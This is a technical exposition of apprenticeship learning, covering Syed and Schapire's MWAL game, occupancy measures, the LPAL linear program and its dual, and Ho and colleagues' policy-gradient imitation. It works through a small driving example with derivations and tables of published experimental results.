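The game also uses the demonstrations only as a benchmark, not as evidence about the weights. An observer who assumed the half-fast expert was optimal could infer that the weights are (1/5, 4/5), because only those weights make a driver indifferent between slow and fast. This inference requires an expert who is optimal for some permitted reward, and the dawdling expert is not optimal for any.

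The worst case also depends on the units of the features. Syed asks whether an apprentice would drive faster if the designer measured speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour, and shows that rescaling features can change the solution of a game substantially. If the safety feature in the driving example is halved, the class can still express all the same preferences between policies, but fast-and-recover's margins over the dawdling expert are now 4/15 on speed and only 2/15 on safety. The apprentice can raise the smaller margin by driving slowly some of the time, so the best choice becomes a mixture with probability 2/27 on slow, and v* becomes 4/27. Units do not matter when v* = 0, because the solutions are then all the policies that match or beat the expert on every feature, whatever the scale.

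### The MWAL algorithm

Von Stengel's conversion of a matrix game to a linear program needs a variable for every column, and this matrix has a column for every deterministic policy. But it has only k rows, and for given weights the apprentice can find its best column by solving an MDP, without examining the others. Freund and Schapire (1996) showed in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* how to solve a game approximately by playing it repeatedly while one player gradually adjusts its choices. Their method suits a game with few rows and a vast number of columns, and Syed and Schapire built their algorithm on it.

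The algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), takes as input the features, the transition probabilities, an estimate μ̂_E of the expert's feature expectations, and a number of rounds T. Syed and Schapire also sketch a version for unknown transition probabilities. MWAL runs as follows.

1. Set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), a number below 1 that controls how fast the weights change.
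2. Give every feature a raw weight W(i) = 1.
3. Divide the raw weights by their sum to obtain w.
4. Compute an optimal policy π for the reward w · φ.
5. Compute the feature expectations μ(π).
6. For each feature, rescale the margin to g(i) = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ(π) − μ̂_E(i)) + 2)/4.
7. Multiply each raw weight W(i) by β raised to the power g(i).
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 until T rounds are complete, then return the mixed policy that follows each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

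Step 6 rescales the margins to lie between 0 and 1. The features are between −1 and 1, so each margin is between −2/(1 − γ) and 2/(1 − γ). The step multiplies the margin by 1 − γ, adds 2 and divides by 4.

Step 7 is the adversary's move. It shrinks the raw weights most for the features on which the new policy does best relative to the expert, so the division in step 3 then shifts weight towards the features on which the apprentice is weakest. Steps 4 and 5 are the apprentice's move, and they involve the same two time-consuming computations as a round of the projection algorithm. The final mixture needs no quadratic program because all the probabilities are equal.

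Against the dawdling expert, MWAL finds the answer in the first round. It starts with equal weights, for which fast-and-recover is optimal. That policy's margins on the two features are equal, so the weights never change and MWAL selects the same policy every round. An inaccurate estimate of the expert doesn't necessarily change the answer. With the estimate of (7/6, 7/6) from the three recordings, fast-and-recover still has the best guaranteed margin, though the margin appears to be 13/30 when it is actually 4/15.

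The algorithm takes longer with the half-fast expert. Fast-and-recover is again optimal under equal weights, but now it scores higher than the expert on speed and lower on safety, so the algorithm moves weight from speed to safety. When the weight on speed drops below 1/5, the slow policy becomes optimal, and selecting it moves weight back to speed. In a run of 1,000 rounds, the algorithm selects fast-and-recover in each of the first 342. After that, it switches between the two policies, and the weight on speed stays near 1/5.

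The switching settles into the right proportions because, in each round, the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights changes in proportion to the difference between the two margins. That difference is 8/9 for fast-and-recover and 10/9 in the other direction for slow, so the changes cancel when fast-and-recover occurs five times for every four times slow does. This gives fast-and-recover the probability of 5/9 found above.

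The early rounds distort the average, but less so in a longer run. Over 1,000 rounds, fast-and-recover makes up about 71 per cent of the mixture, which falls about 0.06 short of the expert's safety total. Over 100,000 rounds, the share is 57 per cent and the shortfall is 0.006.

Neither slow nor fast-and-recover is enough on its own here, since each does worse than the expert on one feature. Whatever the true reward is, at least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee by itself, as with Abbeel and Ng's list of policies, but which one depends on that unknown reward.

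### Why repeated play converges

The proof uses the adversary's average regret, which is the average rescaled margin it conceded minus the lowest average it could have conceded with one set of weights chosen in hindsight and kept in every round.

Let Lₜ be the rescaled margin in round t, which is the average of the numbers g(i) under the adversary's weights. The raw weights initially sum to k. Since β^x ≤ 1 − (1 − β)x for any x between 0 and 1, round t multiplies the sum by at most 1 − (1 − β)Lₜ, which is at most e^(−(1 − β)Lₜ). After T rounds, the sum is therefore at most k e^(−(1 − β)ΣLₜ).

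But the sum cannot be smaller than the raw weight of any single feature i, which is β raised to the power Σgₜ(i). Putting the two facts together and taking logarithms gives, for every feature i,

Σₜ Lₜ ≤ [ln(1/β) Σₜ gₜ(i) + ln k] / (1 − β).

With the value of β in step 1, this becomes Freund and Schapire's bound on the average regret:

Δ_T = √(2 ln k / T) + ln k / T.

The bound shrinks towards zero as T grows, and it holds whatever policies the apprentice chooses. It depends on the number of features, k, only through log k, because the raw weights initially sum to k and the proof takes the logarithm of that sum.

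In each round, the apprentice responds to the weights with an optimal policy. Because it sees the weights first, it always obtains at least the value of the game, so the average conceded margin is at least that value on the rescaled measure. By the regret bound, the average margin would have been at least the game value minus Δ_T even under the best fixed weights in hindsight.

For fixed weights, the average margin over the T rounds equals the margin of the mixed policy that follows each round's policy with probability 1/T. MWAL returns this mixed policy, so its worst-case margin over the permitted rewards is within Δ_T of the game value. Freund and Schapire use the same chain of inequalities to prove the minimax theorem. Syed contrasts the method with fictitious play, an older procedure in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. Fictitious play also converges,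 but the classic theorem gives no explicit rate.

### How many rounds MWAL needs

Syed and Schapire's guarantee is that, with high probability and given enough demonstrations,

V(apprentice) ≥ V(expert) + v* − ε

whenever

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²).

The number ε′ is at most ε/3. In the proof, one third of the tolerance covers the adversary's regret, and the other two cover the sampling error in μ̂_E, which enters the argument twice. Other errors leave less to divide. If each computed policy falls short of optimal by up to ε_P, each computed feature total is off by up to ε_F, and cutting off the recordings costs up to ε_H, then

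ε′ ≤ [ε − (2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1 − γ))]/3.

The formula gives about 18,700 rounds for 100 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and no other errors. Policy values in this case lie between −10 and 10, so the tolerance is 5 per cent of their range.

The published constant appears to be too small. Converting the regret from the 0-to-1 scale back to the original units multiplies it by 4/(1 − γ), but the proof in Syed's thesis uses a factor of only 1/(1 − γ). Including the 4 makes the required number of rounds 16 times larger, or about 298,000 in this example. The bound still grows at the same rate with the number of features and the accuracy required.

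MWAL's bound improves on Abbeel and Ng's 2004 bound by growing more slowly with the number of features, k. Ignoring constant factors, the 2004 bound is about 69,000 for the same example, while the corresponding expression for MWAL, ln k/(ε(1 − γ))², is about 460. Going from 100 features to 200 raises the MWAL bound by 15 per cent but more than doubles the older one. Both are only upper bounds.

### Learning without an expert

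The game still makes sense when there are no demonstrations. Setting μ_E to zero changes the objective to

max_ψ min_w w · μ(ψ),

whose solution is the policy with the highest value under the worst permitted reward. MWAL needs no other change. The game value now refers to the policy's own value instead of its lead over someone else, and the guarantee becomes V(apprentice) ≥ v* − ε. In the driving example, the solution is fast-and-recover. Its lower total is 8/5, while the slow policy's lower total is 0.

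This policy has no guarantee relative to any particular driver. Fast-and-recover would do worse than the half-fast expert if only safety mattered. The solution also depends on where the designer places the zero of each feature. Suppose safety is 0 in Lane and −1 in Ditch, instead of 1 and 0. Every policy's safety total then drops by 2, so the order of the policies under any weights stays the same. But fast-and-recover now has totals of (8/5, −2/5) and slow has (0, 0), so the worst-case solution is never to drive fast. With an expert, the change would make no difference, because the expert's safety total would also drop by 2, leaving every margin unchanged.

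### The 2007 car simulator

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a small simulator, in which a car drives through random traffic on a three-lane highway. They gave all three features the correct sign. The collision feature is 0 when the car touches another car and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature is 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise, and the speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds. This toy test used artificial demonstrators and included no measure of how much the results varied between runs.

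The fast expert drives at top speed and is indifferent to collisions. The bad expert is the deliberately bad driver described earlier.

| Demonstrator | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast expert | Projection | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast expert | MWAL | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
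| Bad expert | Projection | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | MWAL | medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad expert is a more extreme version of the dawdling driver. MWAL's policy is better than the expert's on all three features, so v* is positive and the apprentice can safely ignore the demonstration.

For the fast expert, by contrast, v* = 0, because always driving at top speed is optimal if only speed matters. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any improvement, but MWAL still more than halved the collisions. Syed explains that the apprentice cannot slow down to avoid the remaining ones, because the adversary could then put all the weight on speed.

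The improvement arises because MWAL's weights never reach exactly zero, so each policy it computes avoids collisions wherever it can do so without doing worse on the other features. Syed also proves that, under certain technical conditions, the multiplicative-weights method maximises the smallest margin, then the next smallest, and so on.

Without a demonstrator, MWAL learned to drive as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road. Syed and Schapire call this the best policy for the worst-case reward, and the scale of the features helps to explain its caution. The speed feature is never below 1/2 and the other two are never above it, so the adversary never gains by putting weight on speed. A slower car that avoided collisions and stayed on the road equally well would therefore have the same worst case. MWAL still chooses medium speed over slow because it always keeps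 some weight on speed.

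## Occupancy measures and the linear program

MWAL solves a new MDP in every round and returns a mixture of all the policies it has computed. In 2008 Syed and colleagues instead solved a single linear program to get one stationary policy. Both changes come from describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, an idea that Abbeel and Ng had left for future work.

### Counting visits

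The occupancy measure of a policy gives, for every state s and action a, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a in s:

x(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)],

where 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The agent is in exactly one state and takes exactly one action at each step, so the entries always sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). In the driving example this sum is 2.

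| Policy | Slow in Lane | Fast in Lane | Recover in Ditch | Stay in Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast-and-recover | 0 | 8/5 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Fast-and-stay | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Half-fast expert | 8/9 | 8/9 | 2/9 | 0 |

Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action, and adding up, gives the policy's value. Feature expectations come from the same calculation with a feature in place of the reward:

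μᵢ(π) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. The speed total is the "fast in Lane" column, and the safety total is the sum of the two Lane columns.

Feature expectations are therefore weighted sums of occupancies, and they usually contain much less information. Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 gridworld has 65,536 state-action pairs but only 64 features. If speed were the only feature in the driving example, fast-and-stay would have a speed total of 4/3, and so would a mixture that follows fast-and-recover with probability 5/6 and slow otherwise. These two policies have different occupancy measures, because the first driver stays in the ditch and the second always leaves it, but their feature expectations are the same.

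If the designer supplies a separate feature for every state-action pair, the feature expectations are the occupancies themselves, so no information is lost. Syed and colleagues remark that the apprentice then knows essentially nothing about which policies are better than others. Since the occupancies always sum to 1/(1 − γ), a policy that visits one pair more often than the expert must visit another less often. The adversary can put all the weight on the less-visited pair, so the apprentice's only safe choice is to copy the expert exactly.

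### The Bellman flow constraints

A list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure only if it satisfies the Bellman flow constraints, which consist of one equation per state. They require every visit to a state to be either the start of a trajectory or a transition from an earlier state. For example, a driver who never goes fast cannot spend any time in the ditch.

Let α(s) be the probability that an episode starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. A visit to s is either the start of the episode or the result of a visit to some s′ one step earlier. The later visit has one more step of discounting, so it counts γ times as much as the earlier one. Adding up all the visits gives

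Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s,

where the sum on the right runs over all state-action pairs (s′, a′). The constraints also require x(s, a) ≥ 0. In the driving example, the two equations are

- Lane: x(slow) + x(fast) = 1 + ½[x(slow) + ½x(fast) + x(recover)]
- Ditch: x(recover) + x(stay) = ½[½x(fast) + x(stay)].

Fast-and-recover satisfies the second equation because it recovers 2/5 times, which is a quarter of 8/5.

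All these conditions are linear, and the vectors that satisfy them form a convex polytope, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. In the driving example, the polytope is again a triangle with the same three policies at its corners. The same problem is nonlinear in the action probabilities. For example, a driver who goes fast with probability p and always recovers has a safety total of 8/(4 + p). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that, in general, finding the best policy is a nonconvex problem in the policy's parameters but a linear program in occupancies.

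### From a feasible vector back to a policy

The derivation shows that every policy's occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints. An apprentice that searches over vectors x also needs the converse, so that it never ends up with a vector that no policy can produce. Theorem 2 of the 2008 paper supplies it. If x satisfies the constraints, it is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b),

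where b runs over the actions in s. In other words, the policy takes each action in proportion to its share of the visits to the state. Conversely, if x is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, this formula returns that policy.

To prove the first part, take any x that satisfies the constraints and define π by the formula. Multiplying the flow equation for s by π(a | s) gives

x(s, a) = π(a | s) [α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)].

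Let y be the true occupancy measure of π. It satisfies the same equations, because a stationary policy takes action a on a fraction π(a | s) of its visits to s. Subtracting one set of equations from the other removes α, so the difference d = x − y satisfies

d(s, a) = γ π(a | s) Σ d(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′).

Now take absolute values and add over all states and actions. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, and so do the transition probabilities from each pair (s′, a′), which leaves

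Σ |d(s, a)| ≤ γ Σ |d(s, a)|.

Since γ is less than 1, this is possible only if every difference is zero, so x = y. Syed and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that the matrix of the equations is invertible.

The result was already known in 2008. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) takes it from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs, where it appears as a one-to-one match between stationary policies and occupancy measures. The exception is states that a policy never visits, where the formula divides zero by zero and any choice of action is consistent with the occupancy measure. For example, a driver who always goes slow never enters the ditch, so his occupancy measure is the same whether or not he would recover from it. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, avoid the exception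 by assuming that an episode can start in any state.

### Turning a mixed policy into a stationary one

A mixed policy's occupancy measure is the weighted average of its component policies' occupancy measures. The flow constraints are linear, so this average also satisfies them, and Theorem 2 gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. The mixed and stationary policies therefore have the same value under every reward function, including those that the features cannot express.

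Against the half-fast expert, the solution of the game was to follow fast-and-recover with probability 5/9 and slow with probability 4/9. Averaging the rows of the occupancy table with these probabilities gives

- fast in Lane: 5/9 × 8/5 = 8/9
- slow in Lane: 4/9 × 2 = 8/9
- recover in Ditch: 5/9 × 2/5 = 2/9.

The stationary policy therefore drives fast half the time in Lane and always recovers, which is exactly what the half-fast expert does.

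Averaging the action probabilities instead would give a driver who goes fast in Lane with probability 5/9. Its safety total is 72/41, about 0.02 below the expert's 16/9, so the guarantee no longer holds. Averaging occupancies accounts for the fact that the slow policy never leaves Lane, and so makes up half of the mixture's Lane visits even though the mixture selects it with probability only 4/9.

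Syed gives two reasons for preferring the stationary version. First, a mixed policy starts by choosing one of its policies at random, and its guarantee is an average over that choice. The stationary policy's guarantee is also an average, but over chance events throughout the episode. Second, a mixed policy's behaviour is hard to describe if the policies in the mixture differ greatly.

*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) relies on the more general fact that any policy, not just a mixture, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, even if it depends on the whole history. Discounting matters here because it keeps the totals finite. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives a counterexample with infinite totals, in which a policy chooses between two actions at random on the first step and takes the first action from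 then on. Its expected number of second actions is 1/2. No stationary policy matches this, because its expected number is zero if it never takes the second action and infinite otherwise.

Syed and colleagues first used the conversion in a variant of MWAL called MWAL-Dual. In each round, MWAL-Dual finds an optimal policy for the current weights w by solving the linear program

maximise Σ [w · φ(s, a)] x(s, a) subject to the Bellman flow constraints.

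The solution is an occupancy measure, and summing the features weighted by this measure gives the feature expectations. After the last round, the algorithm averages the occupancy measures from all rounds and returns the corresponding stationary policy. It has the same guarantee as MWAL. Averaging occupancy measures in this way would also convert the projection algorithm's mixture into a stationary policy, if the designer can compute the occupancy measure of each policy in the mixture.

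### Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning

MWAL-Dual still changes the weights round by round. But the apprentice's margin on each feature is a linear function of x, so one program can search for the best smallest margin directly. Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL) introduces a variable B for the smallest margin and solves

maximise B over B and x, subject to

- B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − μ̂_E(i) for every feature i
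- Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

It then returns the stationary policy π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b). The first group of constraints keeps B at or below the margin on every feature, so maximising B maximises the smallest margin subject to the flow constraints. With exact expert totals, the optimal B is the game value v*.

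For the dawdling expert, whose totals are (4/3, 4/3), the feature constraints are

- speed: B ≤ x(fast) − 4/3
- safety: B ≤ x(slow) + x(fast) − 4/3.

Since x(slow) cannot be negative, the safety margin is never the smaller of the two, so the problem is to maximize x(fast). The Ditch equation rearranges to x(fast) = 4x(recover) + 2x(stay), so for the same amount of time in the ditch, a driver who recovers can do twice as much fast driving as one who stays. The visits must sum to 2, so the best solution is x(fast) = 8/5 and x(recover) = 2/5, with the other two at zero. This is the fast-and-recover policy that also solved the game, and it gives B = 8/5 − 4/3 = 4/15.

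For the half-fast expert, the linear program has a single solution, B = 0 with the expert's own occupancies. MWAL only approaches this solution as the number of rounds grows.

On the 128 by 128 grid, LPAL's variables are 65,536 occupancies and B, whereas von Stengel's conversion of the matrix game would need a variable for every deterministic policy. The same occupancy variables can represent different policies, so the program does not have to list the policies. If the solver returns a corner of the feasible region, the policy chooses between actions at random in fewer states than there are features. With two features there is at most one such state, which for the half-fast expert is Lane.

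If every estimated expert total is within ε of the true one, LPAL guarantees that

V(apprentice) ≥ V(expert) + v* − 2ε.

The error enters once when the program calculates the margins and again in the comparison with the real expert. Unlike MWAL's guarantee, this one has no term for the number of rounds. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) describes LPAL as limited by its need for accurate expert totals and its need to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. The paper uses a modified program that permits weights of either sign.

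### The dual program as inverse reinforcement learning

LPAL chooses only a policy, but its dual chooses a reward. The dual has a weight wᵢ for each feature constraint and a number V(s) for each flow constraint:

minimise Σₛ α(s) V(s) − w · μ̂_E over w and V, subject to

- V(s) ≥ w · φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a, where the sum runs over next states s′
- wᵢ ≥ 0 for every feature i, and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1.

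We can check that B never exceeds the dual's objective. B is at most the margin on every feature, so it is at most the weighted average of the margins, w · μ(π) − w · μ̂_E. We then multiply the first dual constraint by x(s, a) and sum over all states and actions. The flow constraints turn the left side into Σₛ α(s) V(s) plus a discounted term that also appears on the right. Cancelling this term leaves Σₛ α(s) V(s) ≥ w · μ(π). Hence B ≤ Σₛ α(s) V(s) − w · μ̂_E, and by linear programming duality the optimal values of the two programs are equal.

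For fixed weights, the lowest V(s) that the constraints allow is the largest total reward obtainable from s. The dual therefore minimises the optimal value minus the expert's value over the weights. This is an inverse reinforcement learning problem, because it amounts to finding a reward under which the expert comes closest to being optimal. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) shows that if some permitted reward makes the expert optimal, the dual's solutions are exactly the rewards that do so.

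For the half-fast expert, the unique solution is the weight vector (1/5, 4/5) found earlier. For the dawdling expert, the minimum of 4/15 occurs at every weight on speed from 1/5 to 1, the range in which fast-and-recover is optimal, so a solver can return any of these weights. Junca and Leiva address this ambiguity by adding a penalty that keeps the learned reward close to the designer's prior guess.

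*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the numbers V(s) as shadow prices, where V(s) is the value of one extra unit of visits to state s. For the dawdling expert, V is 8/5 for Lane and 4/5 for Ditch. A start in the ditch is worth half as much because the car needs one unrewarded step to get back.

At the solution, the apprentice can take an action only if the corresponding dual constraint holds with equality, which means that the action is optimal for the weights w. The apprentice's policy is therefore optimal for the reward that the dual finds, but a policy that is optimal for this reward may not solve the apprentice's problem. Under the weights (1/5, 4/5), for example, always driving slow and fast-and-recover are both optimal, yet each does worse than the half-fast expert on one feature. An apprentice that solved only the dual, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning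 on the resulting reward, could end up with either policy. It needs the occupancies to combine them correctly.

### Running times

Syed and colleagues timed LPAL, MWAL-Dual and two ordinary versions of MWAL on gridworlds like Abbeel and Ng's. One MWAL version solved its MDPs by value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value. The other used policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The features marked square regions of the grid, and in each trial the expert was optimal for a randomly chosen true reward. The algorithms received the expert's exact feature expectations. The table gives the average time in seconds, over 10 trials, to find a policy whose value was at least 95 per cent of the expert's.

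| Grid | Regions | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 47.0 | 1.5 |
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 114.1 | 85.3 | 3,652 | 30.5 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 588.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61.4 | 35.3 | 791.6 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 576 | 575.3 | 352.2 | 847.4 | 16.3 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11.1 |

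LPAL was the fastest in every test, but the paper's claimed speed-up of up to two orders of magnitude depends on the comparison. With 64 regions, LPAL was about 2.5 to 7 times as fast as MWAL with policy iteration. It was more than 100 times as fast only on the 48 by 48 grid with a separate region for every cell.

The number of features strongly affects ordinary MWAL's running time because the algorithm evaluates each policy separately on every feature. Going from 64 to 2,304 regions made its policy-iteration version take 40 times as long. The same change increased MWAL-Dual's time by less than half, because MWAL-Dual obtains all the feature expectations from one occupancy measure. It was faster than both ordinary versions in the last row but by far the slowest method in the others, which Syed and colleagues attribute to the overhead of calling the solver in every round. LPAL became faster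 between 576 and 2,304 regions, and they suggest that the extra constraints may have made the linear program easier to solve.

The stopping rule uses the true reward, so a real apprentice could not apply it. The experiment also measures only how quickly the algorithms match a good expert. Every expert was optimal for a permitted reward, so v* was zero and the algorithms could not guarantee any improvement over the expert.

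### Ties among policies that beat the expert

A second experiment reused the three-lane driving simulator, with the features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. Each of three new experts was optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. The "fast" expert drove at top speed but hit other cars and left the road, the "avoid" expert never hit anything, and the "road" expert never left the road. When the true reward was the expert's best feature alone, LPAL and MWAL both matched the expert exactly. The next table gives the average values over 10,000 randomly chosen true weight vectors.

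| Expert | Expert's value | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoid | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both algorithms improved on the experts, but LPAL achieved only between 28 and 39 per cent of MWAL's improvement.

The scale of these numbers is odd. The discounted totals cannot exceed 10 for speed and 5 for each of the other features, so no policy can average more than 20/3 if the three weights sum to 1 and average one third each. The published values would make sense if the researchers drew each weight separately between 0 and 1 without rescaling them, which raises the limit to 10. The comparison holds either way, because rescaling the average weights multiplies every entry in the table by the same factor.

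The two algorithms have the same theoretical guarantee, and Syed and colleagues attribute the difference to how LPAL handles ties. Since each expert is optimal for one feature, v* = 0, and any policy that matches or beats the expert on every feature is a solution with B = 0. A policy that barely matches the expert therefore has the same objective value as one that also avoids every collision, and the solver may return either.

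The driving example has such a tie when the designer adds the negative of speed as a feature. Fast-and-stay and the safer mixture, which has a safety total of 5/3, both give B = 0. As a stationary policy, the mixture drives fast with probability 4/5 in Lane and always recovers. Because of the tie, LPAL could return fast-and-stay, which stays in the ditch.

MWAL never selects fast-and-stay, because it always keeps some weight on safety. Fast-and-recover earns more than fast-and-stay if the net weight on speed is zero or positive, and slow earns more than fast-and-stay if it is negative. MWAL's mixture approaches the safer solution as the number of rounds grows.

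Syed speculates in his thesis that this kind of behaviour accounts for the experimental results. He proves that multiplicative weights maximise each successive margin, which he calls lexicographic optimality, but the proof requires that no two margins of the optimal solution are equal. He also constructs games in which the method fails. In one of these, with a = 0.4 and ε = 0.05, the best solution gives the player payoffs of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 against the opponent's three choices. Multiplicative weights, run for long enough at a fixed β, leave the third payoff no higher than 0.45, because the weight on the third choice becomes so small that tiny gains on the first two matter more. A designer therefore cannot always count on MWAL to make better choices, as it did in the car simulator.

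Linear programming can also break ties. Syed describes a procedure by Miltersen and Sørensen that finds a lexicographically optimal solution by solving a sequence of linear programs, one for each successive margin. A simpler fix is to solve one more program that maximises the sum of the margins while keeping each at or above v*. In the driving example, this chooses the policy with a safety total of 5/3. In the simulator, if the random weights have equal averages, the average score depends only on the sum of the three totals, so the policy it chooses would score at least as well on average as any other that meets the guarantee. LPAL's poor results there come from its objective, not from using a linear program. Syed and colleagues proposed a different remedy, based on techniques for computing robust strategies in games, and left it for future work.

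### Known dynamics and the size of the program

The designer must know every transition probability to write down the flow constraints. MWAL can do without these probabilities if another method can compute good policies and estimate their feature expectations, for example by running a simulator. MWAL-Dual also requires them, which Syed calls a significant drawback. He points to Wang and colleagues' dual forms of value iteration and Q-learning, which work directly with occupancy measures. Dual Q-learning does not need the transition probabilities and could replace the linear program inside MWAL-Dual.

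LPAL also has one variable for each state-action pair, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state. Ten quantities that take ten values each give ten billion states. Kamoutsi and colleagues therefore regard LPAL as exact for small MDPs but intractable for large ones. For large MDPs, later methods solve approximate versions of the program.

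## From a fixed set of rewards to a trained classifier

LPAL needs every transition probability and a variable for every state-action pair, so it cannot train a driving policy that takes hundreds of sensor readings as input. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) removed both requirements. In its method, the apprentice runs its current policy, compares the outcome with the expert's recordings and adjusts the policy slightly. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the GAIL algorithm, which also replaces the designer's features with a neural network.

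### One objective for every reward class

Ho and colleagues start from an objective that covers all the earlier methods. For a given reward class, it is the apprentice's largest shortfall against the expert:

δ(π) = max over R in the class of [V_R(π_E) − V_R(π)],

where V_R(π) is the value of π under the reward R. The apprentice looks for the policy that makes δ as small as possible. If δ(π) ≤ 0, the policy does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the class. Different classes turn δ into different measures of how far the apprentice is from the expert.

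Suppose first that the class consists of all weight vectors of length at most 1. The shortfall under w is w · (μ_E − μ(π)), which is largest when w is the unit vector in the direction of μ_E − μ(π). Then δ(π) = ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂, the distance that the projection algorithm reduces. This class includes all the weight vectors that Abbeel and Ng used for their guarantee.

If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, δ(π) is the largest shortfall on any single feature, as in Syed and Schapire's game. It equals −B in LPAL, and its smallest possible value is −v*.

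Now let the class contain every reward function with values between −1 and 1, with no features at all. The shortfall is Σ R(s, a)(x_E(s, a) − x(s, a)), where x_E and x are the two occupancy measures. The adversary can choose R separately for each pair. It picks 1 wherever the expert visits more often and −1 wherever the apprentice does, which gives

δ(π) = Σ |x_E(s, a) − x(s, a)|.

Multiplying an occupancy measure by 1 − γ turns it into a probability distribution over state-action pairs. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences, so δ(π) is 2/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the expert's distribution and the apprentice's.

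The table compares the three classes when the expert is the dawdling driver.

| Reward class | What δ measures | δ for fast-and-recover | δ for fast-and-stay | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of length at most 1 | distance between feature expectations | 0.38 | 0 | fast-and-stay |
| Non-negative weights summing to 1 | shortfall on the worst feature | −0.27 | 0 | fast-and-recover |
| All rewards from −1 to 1 | total variation distance, times 2/(1 − γ) | 1.33 | 0 | fast-and-stay |

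Only the middle class lets δ fall below zero, because the other two contain −R whenever they contain R.

### Policy gradients in place of planning

The earlier algorithms search over whole policies or occupancy measures. Ho and colleagues instead use a policy π_θ whose action probabilities depend smoothly on parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and reduce δ by gradient descent on θ.

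Let R* be the reward at which the shortfall is largest. For a small change in θ, the apprentice can treat R* as fixed, because a slight shift away from the maximum has no first-order effect. The expert's value does not depend on θ either. The gradient of δ is therefore the gradient of V_R*(π_θ) with its sign reversed, so reducing δ amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward R*. The standard policy gradient formula gives

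∇V(π_θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ)],

where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. The apprentice can estimate this from recorded episodes without knowing the transition probabilities. The first of the two algorithms in the paper, IM-REINFORCE, takes its name from Ronald Williams's 1992 method REINFORCE. Each iteration has four steps.

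1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Find the reward in the class under which the policy falls furthest short of the recorded expert.
3. Estimate the policy gradient for that reward, using the discounted rewards that followed each recorded action in place of Q.
4. Change θ by a small step in the direction of this gradient.

Step 2 needs only a formula for the feature weights. When the weights are restricted to the unit ball, the formula is w = (μ̂_E − μ̂(π)) / ‖μ̂_E − μ̂(π)‖₂, which has the same direction as the projection algorithm's weights. When the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, all the weight goes to the feature where μ̂(π) falls furthest below μ̂_E.

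In the driving example, suppose an apprentice with the ball as its reward class starts at fast-and-recover and watches the half-fast expert. The difference in totals is (−32/45, 8/45), so w = (−4, 1)/√17. Under these weights, the reward in Lane is about −0.73 for driving fast and 0.24 for driving slow. The projection algorithm would compute the optimal policy for this reward, which is to always drive slow, and mix it with the old policy. IM-REINFORCE only lowers the probability of driving fast slightly, then recomputes the weights. Repeated steps move the probability towards 1/2, where the apprentice matches the expert. If a step goes past 1/2, the weights change to (4, −1)/√17 and the next step raises the probability again. Because the weights have length 1 however close the apprentice is to the expert, the apprentice settles only if the steps become smaller.

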